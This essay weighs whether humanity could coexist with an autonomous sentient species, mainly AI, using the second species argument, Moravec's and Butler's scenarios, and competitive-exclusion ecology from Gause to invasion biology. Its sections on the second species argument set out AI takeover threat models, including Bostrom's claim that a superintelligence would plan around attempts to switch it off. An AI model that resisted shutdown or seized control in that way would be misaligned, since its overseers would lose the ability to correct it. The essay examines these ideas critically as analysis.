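# Can humanity and another autonomous sentient species share a planet? Arguments from evolution and competition for resources

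## What would it mean for two intelligent species to share a planet?

*Homo sapiens* is the last surviving human species, and the only species that writes or builds machines. Neanderthals and other kinds of human lived at the same time as modern people until tens of thousands of years ago. Since then, nobody has had to deal with a rival of comparable ability. Biologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked whether humans and such a rival could coexist permanently, or whether competition for land, energy and materials would leave one of them extinct or under the other's control. The rival could in principle come from another planet or from genetic engineering, but most people who write about it now have AI in mind.

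Ecologists say that two populations coexist if both persist indefinitely and each can recover when it becomes rare. The recovery condition matters because two populations can overlap for centuries while one slowly declines. The definition does not require the two to be equals or both to govern themselves.

### Autonomous, sentient, species

An autonomous species, as the term is used here, can maintain itself, reproduce and choose its actions without human help or permission. An AI model that a company has copied onto thousands of servers does not qualify, because people still pay for the servers, supply the power and make the repairs. In remarks that Elon University has collected, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described robots that would qualify and called them "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In his scenario, a firm sends a small colony of robots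 into space, where they use local ores and sunlight to build whatever they need, including more robots. The firm then goes bankrupt, and nobody is left to supervise them.

A sentient being can have experiences that are good or bad for it. Sentience is distinct from intelligence. A newborn lamb is very probably sentient but can plan almost nothing, while a chess program plans well but hardly anyone thinks it is sentient.

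"Species" is the loosest of the three words. Biologists most often define a species as a group whose members can produce fertile young with each other but, as a rule, not with outsiders. This definition doesn't work for machines that copy themselves. Copies of a program are identical until someone changes them, and engineers can train one model on the outputs of another, which passes traits between lineages. Thousands of copies can also run at once from a single set of weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so it is hard to say what counts as one individual.

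In this loose sense, a species is a lineage whose members give rise to more of their kind and pass on their traits with some variation. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems already meet this description, because companies deploy copies of them, training alters them, and they compete for computing power. Machines don't have to want offspring for this to happen, because the versions that people copy more become more common. But the phrase "a second species" can mislead, because it suggests a bloc with common interests, while lineages of machines might well compete harder with one another than with people.

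### Five ways it could end

People who argue about sharing a planet often run together outcomes that differ a great deal for those who live through them:

- extinction, which befell the dodo after sailors reached Mauritius;
- absorption by interbreeding or merger, as with the Neanderthals, some of whose DNA survives in most living people;
- survival as a remnant, like the mountain gorilla in its few protected forests;
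- survival under the other's rule, which is the situation of cattle;
- independent coexistence, as lions and spotted hyenas manage on the same African plains.

Extinction and absorption both rule out coexistence in the ecologists' sense, although an absorbed population leaves descendants. Cattle clearly coexist with humans in this sense, since they are far more numerous than their extinct wild ancestor, the aurochs, ever was. The mountain gorilla is a doubtful case because its numbers can recover only while people choose to guard the forest. But few readers who ask whether humanity could share a planet would count living as cattle do as sharing it. A writer who predicts coexistence and a writer who predicts that humans will lose may therefore expect the same outcome, so it helps to check which of the five outcomes each has in mind.

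The coexistence of lions and hyenas is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because neither species can redesign its hunting methods in a decade or fence off the plain. There is no living example of two species that both make tools and plan for the long term coexisting independently.

### From Butler to the gorilla problem

This worry appeared in print less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became known as a novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. People selected them for usefulness, as nature selects among animals. He wrote that people were daily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would be to machines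 what intellect had been to humans. He predicted that man would eventually become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler expected that life to be comfortable. He reasoned that people generally treat their animals kindly because they need them, and that machines would need people to build, fuel and mend them. He thought this would hold only until machines could reproduce without human hands, a day he considered very remote. Being needed is also a limited protection, because a farmer who depends on his flock has good reason to keep sheep but much less reason to keep any particular sheep or to consider what the sheep want. Butler ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter is satirical enough that it is hard to tell how much of it he believed. Lo and Zhao open their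 paper with his sentence about kindness and argue that dependence on people favours helpful machines only where people direct their support to the machines that help them.

More than a century later, Moravec expected the dependence to end. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that human DNA would be "out of a job" once intelligent machines could carry on human culture and build their own successors. He did not think this had to be unpleasant. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) pictured whole populations living on the taxes of fully automated companies, in what he called a long and comfortable retirement. Without those taxes, he expected rival robot firms to bid against each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. That passage comes from his book *Robot*, and the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted it in *Why the future doesn't need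 us* (Joy, 2000).

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known name, the gorilla problem. The problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In *AI risk management navigating myths and realities*, Campanella (2024) explains to general readers that the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the lineage that later marginalized gorillas.

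*The Merge*, by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, argues that if two species want the same thing and only one can have it, "they are going to have conflict". (Some later lists date the remark to 2015, but it comes from late 2017. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, answered it as a new piece on 7 December of that year.) Altman was referring to being the dominant species, and his argument depends heavily on that choice, because two populations can divide land or electricity but by definition only one can be dominant. He preferred a merger of people and machines, which belongs under absorption in the list above. Otherwise, he thought, humans would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, a term taken from the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Hudson pointed out that a merger assumes the machines will want to bring people along.

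### The second species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave this line of thought the name that stuck, the "second species" argument (Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*). The plainest statement of its premises is in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page by a research group that catalogues arguments about AI and human extinction:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
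2. So if another "species" appeared with abilities superior to those of humans, humans would lose control over the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered a reason to think that the first premise depends on cognition. He argues that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reason to get rid of humans but failed because humans foresee threats and plan around them. A superintelligent machine would be better than humans at this, so it would foresee and plan around attempts to switch it off.

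The second premise combines a claim about losing control with a claim about losing value, and the first could be true without the second. Humans might lose control to a successor that did exactly what they would have wanted, in which case little of value would be lost. The argument therefore needs a claim about what the successor wants, which Ngo supplies. In his version, AI systems become much more intelligent than people and are autonomous agents with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and as a result they gain control of humanity's future. He claims only that there is a significant chance of this if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses the short version when he has two sentences to explain the danger, but calls it "very far from airtight logic". One gap he names is that people get to build AI systems, whereas the gorilla's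 ancestors had no say in what humans would be like.

AI Impacts lists three objections to the argument.

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but nobody would say that elephants dominate moths, so there is no general law that the more intelligent animal dominates. However, elephants and moths want hardly any of the same things, so elephants would gain little from dominance, and the argument doesn't depend on a general law. It assumes that humans became dominant because of their cognition, and that a further step of the same kind would have a similar effect. Both may be true, but a single case is weak support for a claim about what superior minds do in general.

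"Cognitive ability" is also vague. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but that gives it no power over people. Ngo partly addresses this by referring to the tasks by which humans "maintain and exert" control, by which he means coordinating complex societies and deploying advanced technology. A machine that surpassed people at those tasks would be a rival. But superiority at those tasks is harder to establish, because high scores in mathematics don't show that a system could hold a coalition together or run a supply chain against opposition.

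The remaining objection is that human power may come from culture, the store of knowledge, tools and institutions that people pass on, since a single human, however clever, dominates very little. If so, a machine cleverer than any person would not automatically come to rule. But AI systems learn from what people have written, so they start with much of that store, and Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among many AI systems to matter a great deal. On this view, the rival is a population of machines that share what they learn rather than one brilliant machine, and people keep an advantage for as long as they control the factories, power stations and courts.

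### The competition argument

A different argument reaches a similar fear without any claim about superior minds. It concerns numbers and resources, where the second species argument concerns control. Its steps are these:

1. The newcomer reproduces, and its numbers grow whenever it has resources to spare.
2. It needs some resource that humans also need, and the supply of that resource limits both populations.
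3. It uses the resource more efficiently, so it can keep growing when the supply is too scarce, or the price too high, for humans to replace themselves.
4. Nothing else stops its growth before that point: no law, no refuge for humans, no restraint of its own.
5. The share left for each human therefore falls below the subsistence cost (what one individual needs to stay alive and replace itself), and the human population dwindles to nothing.

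Ecologists call this result competitive exclusion. It doesn't require hostility. In the passage that Joy reprinted, the robot firms compete with each other and price humans out "incidentally". Nor does it require sentience or great intelligence, since a weed can crowd out a crop. Conversely, a very intelligent machine that never multiplied might take control of human affairs without affecting the food supply.

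The conclusion depends on all of the first four steps, and any of them could be false. People might keep the power to decide which machines get copied. Machines might live largely on resources that people cannot use. Moravec expected robot industry to move to places too hot, dry or poisonous for humans. He also thought that taxes could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. That would prevent the fourth step for as long as governments could collect the taxes.

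### What sentience adds

Sentience doesn't affect whether the competition argument is sound, but it greatly affects what people may do about the competition. If the newcomer feels nothing, people who ban building it or cap its numbers lose only the use they would have had from it. If it is sentient, its own interests also count, and deleting its members or stopping them from reproducing would need the kind of justification people demand for doing the same to other sentient beings. Preventing the population from ever existing is a harder case because no one yet exists to be wronged, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when good lives never begin.

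Moravec wrote that there should be "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage without a vote, because a designer can build a robot to enjoy its role. If the enjoyment is real, this is an adequate reply to the charge of cruelty. It doesn't settle whether it is fair to make a mind that is content to serve, and it doesn't apply to machines whose designers tried to make them content and failed.

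According to the second species argument, a future without human control has lost most of its value. Someone who thinks sentient machines could live well might see that future as a smaller loss, and Moravec allowed that some people would see such machines as a "worthy successor". That view is little comfort to displaced humans, and it fails if the machines have no experiences.

Carlsmith objects to picturing dangerous AIs as machines that feel nothing, because a being that threatens people may still have experiences that matter, as enemy soldiers do. He adds that AI systems may have incentives to appear more sentient than they are. A government that capped their numbers would have to do so without knowing whether they were sentient, and it could harm beings that feel or give up land and power to machines that do not.

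## When can two competitors live on the same resources?

According to the competition argument, a more efficient newcomer starves its rival out. Ecologists have watched this happen in test tubes since the 1930s, but they have also watched two competitors persist together in one tube. Whether both survive depends on how much of the same food the two species use and how large a population each can sustain on it.

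### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Moscow biologist G. F. Gause described growing two species of *Paramecium* in the same tube. *Paramecium* is a single-celled organism that eats bacteria and can double its numbers in less than a day, so his 25-day experiment covered many generations. Gause put 20 *P. aurelia* and 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* into five cubic centimetres of salt solution with a measured dose of bacteria. Each day he spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the cells sank, drew off the old liquid and added fresh solution with the same dose. This supplied food at a steady rate, much as sunlight arrives in nature. He also stirred the tube each day, removed a tenth of the contents, counted the cells in that sample and discarded it.

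Gause also grew each species alone in other tubes. In the series with the least food, *P. aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. He compared volumes because one *P. aurelia* is less than half the size of one *P. caudatum*. When he doubled the food, both volumes roughly doubled, so food limited both populations.

In the shared tubes, both species grew for about five days, by which time they were eating all the food Gause supplied. After that, *P. aurelia* kept increasing while *P. caudatum* declined until none remained. Gause attributed this to the sample he pipetted out each day, which removed a tenth of each species and so left room for regrowth. Because *P. aurelia* bred faster, each day it replaced its own losses and took some of the room that *P. caudatum* had lost.

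*P. aurelia* outcompeted *P. caudatum* only under some conditions. The bacterium in these tubes gave off wastes that inhibited *P. caudatum*. Without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* bred faster but *P. aurelia* withstood waste products better, so the winner depended on whether fast breeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), Gause described two competitors that coexisted. He fed *P. aurelia* and a third species, *P. bursaria*, on bacteria and yeast. The bacteria floated in the upper part of the tube, where *P. aurelia* made more use of them, and the yeast sank to the bottom, where *P. bursaria* had the advantage. Both species could live anywhere in the tube. When their proportions shifted, they tended to return to their usual levels, as coexistence requires. But they didn't return from every starting point, because waste products could keep *P.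 aurelia* from recovering.

*P. caudatum*, which lost in the earlier experiment, also survived beside *P. bursaria*. Gause's explanation was that one species ate bacteria and the other ate yeast, according to Macmillan's textbook account, *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources*.

That may not be the whole explanation. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its body that supply it with sugars. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes an experiment in which researchers grew *P. bursaria* with one of two other bacteria-eaters. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when the algae were gone. An observer who recorded only where the animals fed would have missed the sugars from the algae.

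### A principle that is hard to test

The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summed up the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He meant that if two populations don't interbreed, live in the same place and occupy exactly the same niche, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the slower one will eventually die out. He added that no two real processes run at exactly the same rate, so one population will always multiply faster.

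Hardin explained competitive exclusion with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2 per cent interest and another 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, in proportion to what each holds. After enough rounds, the depositor with the higher rate has practically all the money. Gause similarly used a pipette to remove part of the culture from his tubes, taking from each species in proportion to its numbers.

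Hardin also warned that observation alone cannot prove or refute the principle. If an ecologist brings two similar species together and one dies out, the principle looks right. If both survive, the ecologist concludes that their niches must have differed in some unnoticed way and looks for the difference. The ornithologist David Lack reasoned like this about the Galápagos finches. He had thought the differences between their beaks had little to do with food. He changed his mind after reading Gause, because several species of ground finch share the same islands and he thought something must keep them from competing.

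Hardin admitted that this is circular, but he compared it with Newton's first law. Nobody can find a body on which no force acts, so physicists test the law only together with the rest of mechanics. Hardin thought ecologists should likewise test a whole model of a community, and that the principle is useful because it makes them explain every apparent case of coexistence. That is a fair defence of using the principle in research, but it gives much less support to a forecast, because a forecaster needs to know in advance whether two niches differ enough for the species to coexist.

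It can be hard to predict which of two competing species will survive. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was sometimes one and sometimes the other, even though the experimenters held those conditions as constant as they could.

Other biologists thought Hardin had claimed too much. Lamont Cole replied in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that a "trite maxim" could lead people to neglect important evidence. A later review, *Competitive exclusion, coexistence and community structure*, disputed three well-known field cases, including grey squirrels replacing red ones, and argued that ecologists had overlooked other explanations.

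Hardin's statement applies only to "complete" competitors, and humans and a second intelligent species would probably not fit that description. People eat food and machines run on electricity, and even a biological rival would probably not live exactly as people do. The equations behind his principle also cover competitors whose needs overlap only in part.

### The equations

The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the standard equations for competition in the 1920s and early 1930s. Here, population 1 is the residents and population 2 is the newcomers.

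dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The symbols have these meanings:

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of residents and newcomers, and dN/dt is the speed at which a number changes.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per head when resources are plentiful.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the largest numbers that the environment could support indefinitely if the other population were absent.
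- α₁₂ is the competition coefficient of newcomers on residents. If it is 0.05, twenty newcomers hold back the residents' growth as much as one extra resident would.
- α₂₁ is the coefficient of residents on newcomers.

The bracket in each equation is the room left for that population to grow. Residents use up N₁ of their capacity, and newcomers use up another α₁₂N₂. A population stops growing when its bracket is zero and shrinks when its bracket is negative.

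To find out whether the residents can last, imagine that they have almost disappeared and that the newcomers have filled the environment, so that N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂. Each remaining resident then contributes growth at the rate

r₁ × (1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁).

This is positive, and the residents recover, only if α₁₂K₂ is smaller than K₁. The same reasoning with the populations swapped gives the condition for the newcomers. Stable coexistence needs both:

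α₁₂ < K₁/K₂  and  α₂₁ < K₂/K₁

When both conditions hold, the two populations settle at the numbers that make both brackets zero:

N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

If only the newcomers meet their condition, the residents die out. If neither population meets its condition, each can keep the other out once it is numerous, so the one with the head start usually wins.

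The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the conditions. Faster breeding brings the outcome sooner but doesn't normally decide it. Gause's first pair looks like an exception, and his coefficients explain why. He assumed that both species lived on exactly the same food and calculated from their capacities that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. His two coefficients, 1.64 and 0.61, are therefore just the ratios of the capacities, 105/64 and 64/105. This put the pair exactly on the boundary between coexistence and exclusion, where any mixture that uses up the food is in balance. With the overlap complete, the daily sampling was enough to let the faster breeder displace the other.

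The equations are crude, but they fit simple cases well. Vandermeer (1969) grew every possible pair from four single-celled species, including all three of Gause's, and found that the equations seemed to describe each pair adequately.

### A small overlap and a growing newcomer

Suppose an island can support 100 residents or 1,000 newcomers, and each resident uses as much of the newcomers' capacity as one newcomer does, so α₂₁ is 1. The residents cannot drive the newcomers extinct, because α₂₁ is well below K₂/K₁, which is 10. Whether the residents survive depends on α₁₂ and K₂.

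| Newcomers' capacity (K₂) | Effect of one newcomer on residents (α₁₂) | Residents' capacity taken by a full population of newcomers (α₁₂K₂) | Final residents | Final newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | about 53 | about 947 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 | 0 | 10,000 |

In the top row the residents persist, although they lose almost half their number.

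In the middle row, each newcomer takes four times as much from the residents. A full population of newcomers would use up 200 places, but only 100 exist, so the residents die out.

The bottom row is the most relevant to a rival that keeps improving its technology. Each newcomer takes no more from the residents than in the top row, but there are so many more newcomers that the residents die out. This happens well before K₂ reaches 10,000. About 26 residents remain at a capacity of 1,500, about 5 at 1,900, and none at 2,000, so a single doubling is enough. At 10,000, the residents would survive only if α₁₂ were below 0.01. For them to survive as K₂ rises, the overlap has to shrink in proportion, so a small fixed overlap won't protect them indefinitely if the newcomers' capacity keeps growing.

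It also doesn't matter how one counts the newcomers. If a computer program can run as one large copy or a thousand small ones, N₂ and α₁₂ are both arbitrary, but their product α₁₂N₂ is the same either way, because it is the part of the residents' capacity that all the newcomers together use up.

In this example, a losing population can also decline slowly. If the residents can grow by at most 1 per cent a year and K₂ is 2,100, just beyond the limit, a small remaining population halves about every 1,400 years. If K₂ is 10,000, it halves about every 17 years. The long overlap between Neanderthals and modern humans could have been a slow decline of this kind.

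### Chesson's balance

The ecologist Peter Chesson put the condition for coexistence into a form that applies to many models besides this one. Niche differences must be large enough to offset the difference in competitive ability:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Here ρ measures how much the niches overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The ratio κ₁/κ₂ compares the two populations' competitive abilities and is 1 when they are equal. For the Lotka–Volterra equations, ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂)√(α₂₁/α₁₂). Substituting these into Chesson's inequality gives the two conditions derived above.

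On the island, an α₁₂ of 0.05 gives an overlap of about 0.22. The residents' competitive ability is about 0.45 of the newcomers', which is above this limit, so both persist. When K₂ rises to 10,000, the overlap stays the same but the residents' relative ability drops to about 0.045, far below the limit, so the two can no longer coexist.

Written this way, the condition limits how unequal two competitors can be at a given niche overlap if both are to survive. At an overlap of 0.9, neither side can be more than about 11 per cent better than the other. At 0.01, one side can be almost a hundred times better. At 1, their abilities would have to be exactly equal. This is the case of Hardin's complete competitors, and he argued that exact equality never happens. The residents can therefore protect themselves by becoming more competitive or by reducing the overlap. Against a rival that keeps improving,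 becoming more competitive helps only while they can keep pace, whereas reducing the overlap increases the difference in ability that they can survive.

To judge whether two competitors can coexist, ecologists use the invasion test, which checks whether each population can grow when it is rare and the other is common. In a laboratory, they can add a few individuals of one species to an established population of the other. Nobody could do this with humanity, so any answer has to come from estimates of how much the two species' needs overlap and how large a population of each the planet can support. Even if a species passes the test, a bad winter or an epidemic can wipe out a very small group that would have grown in an average year.

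### The paradox of the plankton

If competitive exclusion works as the equations predict, lakes and seas should contain very few kinds of algae. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, G. E. Hutchinson (1961) asked why they contain so many. Most of the algae that drift near the surface live on light, carbon dioxide and much the same dissolved elements, in water that is stirred and fairly uniform. Nutrients are very scarce in summer, so competition should be severe, and one species should eventually displace all the others in a lake.

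Hutchinson noted that the principle follows mathematically from its biological premises, so where it fails, at least one of them must be wrong. The premise usually doubted was equilibrium, the assumption that conditions stay the same long enough for one competitor to displace the other.

In a lake, light, temperature and nutrients often change within weeks, so an alga that is losing in June may be winning in August. If one species is still better on average, fluctuation alone only delays the other's disappearance. The weaker species lasts only if it survives its bad periods, for example as resting cells in the mud, and gains enough in its good periods to make up for them. Harsh conditions can also allow competitors to coexist. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, pointed out that in the Arctic the physical environment often overrides competition, so that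 related plants with extremely similar needs grow side by side.

Predators can also stop the stronger competitor from taking everything, provided they mostly eat whichever species is most common. In the best-known case, the American ecologist Robert Paine kept removing the starfish from a stretch of rocky coast in Washington State in the 1960s. The mussels the starfish had been eating spread over the rock and crowded out many other species.

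The remaining explanation is patchiness. A lake that looks uniform has layers and currents, and a weak competitor can survive if it reaches empty patches first or has somewhere to hide. Gause tested the effect of a hiding place on a predator and its prey. In tubes without one, the predator *Didinium* ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. When he left oatmeal sediment at the bottom, where *Didinium* could not follow, the result varied from tube to tube, in large part by chance because the populations were so small. After six days, the predators had died out in eight of 25 tubes and only the prey remained. In some other tubes, the predators had eaten all the prey.

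Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a model in which any number of species can persist on only four resources. They showed that earlier proofs of exclusion depended on the very restrictive assumption that each species' growth rate rises in a straight line with its resources. So we can't tell whether two species can coexist just by counting the resources they share.

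The plankton suggest that a single superior competitor need not take over, but fluctuating conditions, predators and patchy habitats prevent this only while the stronger species cannot remove them. An intelligent species often can. Humans store grain against bad years, have killed off wolves over much of their range and have drained marshes where other animals lived. A newcomer with better technology could presumably do more of this, and might remove refuges that humans depend on.

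### Competitors that can change α and K

Much of this ecology still applies to intelligent species, because intelligence alone doesn't create more land or energy. But α and K can't be treated as constants here.

Even for yeast, capacities and competitive effects are not constant, and a modest change in the surroundings can reverse the predicted result. Gause grew brewer's yeast (*Saccharomyces*) with a slower-growing yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces*, first with hardly any oxygen and then with somewhat more. The extra oxygen raised the capacity of brewer's yeast from 6.25 to 9.8 units and that of its rival from 3.0 to 6.9. The rival's effect on brewer's yeast fell from 3.05 to 1.25, while the reverse effect rose from 0.40 to 0.85. With these figures, the conditions for coexistence imply that only *Schizosaccharomyces* survives at low oxygen and only brewer's yeast at the higher level. Gause did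 not renew the liquid in these tubes, so alcohol stopped the growth of both before either could displace the other.

Unlike yeast, which cannot control their oxygen supply, people can deliberately change the conditions they live under. Irrigation and artificial fertiliser raised humanity's carrying capacity many times over. Finches need many generations to evolve different beaks, while a society can change its fuel or crops within decades. A newcomer could also change where it lives or what it uses. Machines that moved to deserts or into space would lower α₁₂, while machines that learned to make good use of farmland would raise it.

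Intelligent competitors can also agree to hold back. Hardin observed that people in business understand the exclusion principle without having heard of it. Firms that expect to win praise free competition, while firms that expect to lose try to limit it through a cartel or a new law. Workers form unions for a similar reason, and societies pass laws against monopolies to keep one firm from eliminating the others.

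In the equations, an agreement of this kind caps N₂. On the island with room for 10,000 newcomers, a cap of 1,000 would leave space for 50 residents, but it would hold the newcomers to a tenth of the number they could reach. The residents' survival would depend on the cap holding every year, and by Hardin's reasoning the side that expects to win has the least interest in having a cap.

Intentions matter in another way, because α₁₂ includes every effect the newcomers have on the residents' growth. A hostile newcomer could raise it by destroying things the residents need, even things it has no use for. A helpful newcomer could make it negative by adding more to the residents' capacity than it takes away. The residents would then pass the invasion test at any value of K₂, and would benefit from growth in the newcomers' population. Gause saw a negative coefficient in his tubes. For the first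 day or so, *P. caudatum* grew better beside *P. aurelia* than it did alone, apparently because the extra animals thinned out bacteria that were too dense for it. The benefit disappeared as the food ran down, and *P. aurelia* later displaced *P. caudatum*.

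## How often does a stronger newcomer drive other species extinct?

In theory, a stronger competitor may exclude a weaker one or coexist with it, depending on α and K. Moravec wrote, in the passage that Joy reprinted, that "biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," and he predicted that robots in a free market would affect humans as North American mammals had affected South American ones. We can test his claim about how often species survive against fossils from the meeting of the two American faunas, and against the results of people carrying thousands of species to new places in the past few centuries.

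### When the Americas met

For tens of millions of years, sea separated South America from other continents, and most of its mammals lived nowhere else. In Moravec's account, these were marsupials, the group that includes kangaroos and opossums. He says that when the isthmus of Panama rose, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, nerves and reproductive systems eliminated almost all of them within "a few thousand years".

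Much of this is wrong. Marsupials were only one of South America's main groups of mammals. The online guide *South American Fossil Mammals* also describes the continent's own hoofed animals and the xenarthrans, the group that includes sloths and armadillos. More than 90 marsupial species still live there, over a quarter of the world's total. The exchange was also far slower than Moravec thought. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (2025) dates the closing of the isthmus to about 3 million years ago and notes that some animals had crossed earlier. *The GABI in Southern South America* describes several phases spread over more than nine million years.

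Moravec was right that the exchange was lopsided. Almost half of South America's living mammals descend from northern immigrants, while only about a tenth of North America's descend from southern ones, according to *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today* (2020), a release from the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute. The older explanation was that northern mammals were stronger competitors because they came from a larger landmass where competition had been harder. On this view, they moved south, displaced the natives and split into many new species.

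In 2020, the palaeobiologist Juan Carrillo and his colleagues used about 20,000 fossil records to test several explanations for the imbalance. Northern mammals might have moved at a higher rate, formed more new species after arriving, or been more numerous among the migrants, or southern mammals might have died out faster. Carrillo told Azar (2020), in *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, that the fossils pointed to extinction. Unusually many native mammals disappeared from South America during the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, so fewer southern species remained to go north when traffic between the continents later increased. After correcting for uneven sampling, the team found no sign that northern mammals had caused the imbalance by forming new species faster.

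Nobody knows what killed the southern mammals. Carrillo listed a cooler and drier climate, more effective predators from the north, and parasites or diseases that the immigrants may have carried as possible causes, and thought a combination was likely. He called the idea that the southern mammals were less competitive "oversimplified". Most of the fossils behind his own result come from southern latitudes, especially the Argentine Pampas, and the tropics may have had a different history.

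The sparassodonts, meat-eating relatives of the marsupials, included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms. Their extinction rate rose while northern carnivores were arriving, which makes them look like the best case for competition, but the first of those carnivores were small omnivores that ate rather different food. *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (2024) tested the idea directly and found no support for it.

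Moravec's best example shows that one region's animals can suffer heavy losses after contact with another's. But about half of South America's mammals still have southern ancestry, and competition is only one of several possible causes of the losses.

### What kills native species after an invasion

Modern invasions offer many more cases than the American exchange, and biologists can often observe them directly. Ricciardi (2007) estimates that species now invade new regions at rates several orders of magnitude higher than in prehistory, and concludes that ancient exchanges are only a limited guide to the present.

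The largest survey of the evidence comes from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature. Its factsheet *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts* counts more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500 are invasive and have documented impacts. The share that becomes invasive ranges from about 6 per cent of alien plants to 22 per cent of alien invertebrates, according to IPBES's *Media Release*. So most alien species that establish themselves do no recorded harm, although researchers have not looked closely for harm from many of them.

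Only a minority of newcomers do harm, but that harm can be severe. IPBES found that invasive species were a major factor in 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and the only driver in 16 per cent. It also traced 1,215 local extinctions to 218 invasive species. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (2020) gives a lower count, with alien species among the listed causes for 261 of 782 extinct animals and 39 of 153 extinct plants. The two counts probably differ in how they treat extinctions with no recorded cause. Even in the lower count, alien species rank ahead of hunting and agriculture as a cause.

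Few of these extinctions are known to have been caused by competition. The ecologist Mark Davis reviewed the evidence in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) and found many well-documented extinctions from introduced predators and diseases but few from competition. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines (2008) examined every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an invader and found that predators such as foxes, cats and rats accounted for four-fifths of them, as The New York Times (2008) reported. For example, Nile perch, introduced to Lake Victoria in 1954 as a food fish, began to wipe out the native fish by eating them.

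"If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere ..." Sax told the newspaper. A predator that has other prey can also keep hunting a species that has become rare. A competitor, though, harms a native species only where both need the same limiting resource, and it usually does worse in some places than in others, which leaves places where the native can survive.

Competition can still do severe damage short of extinction. In their *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) attribute roughly a quarter of documented harms to competition, more than to predation. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* cites a case in which introduced fire ants cut the diversity of native ants by 70 per cent, and notes that zebra mussels sharply reduce native mussels and clams but make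 room for other invertebrates.

Location matters as much as the type of invader. About nine in ten of the global extinctions that IPBES blames mainly on invaders happened on islands. Many island animals evolved without mammalian predators and have nowhere to go when one arrives. Continental species more often have part of their range that the invader hasn't reached or can't use. But even islands seldom lose plant species to competition. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species and now has about as many naturalised foreign ones, yet Sax and Gaines counted only three native plant extinctions.

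This record offers some reassurance about a stronger competitor, but less than it seems to. Humans facing a rival that could operate anywhere on Earth would be like an island species, with nowhere else to retreat to and no experience of a more capable opponent. An intelligent rival could kill people directly or spread disease among them, as well as compete with them.

### Extinctions that may still be coming

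Few extinctions by competition have been counted, perhaps partly because most invasions are recent. Competition usually shrinks a population by lowering births or the survival of the young, so a losing population can last for many generations. In the island example in the previous section, a population just past the limit for survival halved only every 1,400 years. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for extinctions that past changes have made inevitable but that have not yet happened. Davis gave this slowness as one possible reason he had found so few cases.

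Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine looked for such a debt in *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013). They studied a Californian landscape where European grasses had taken over the better ground and native plants survived on patches of poor soil. They measured the patches and how seeds moved between them, then used a model to estimate whether the natives would colonise enough empty patches to replace the populations that died out elsewhere. The invasion had made the patches smaller and the ground between them harder to cross, which greatly reduced the natives' chances of surviving. The extinctions the model predicted could take hundreds of years.

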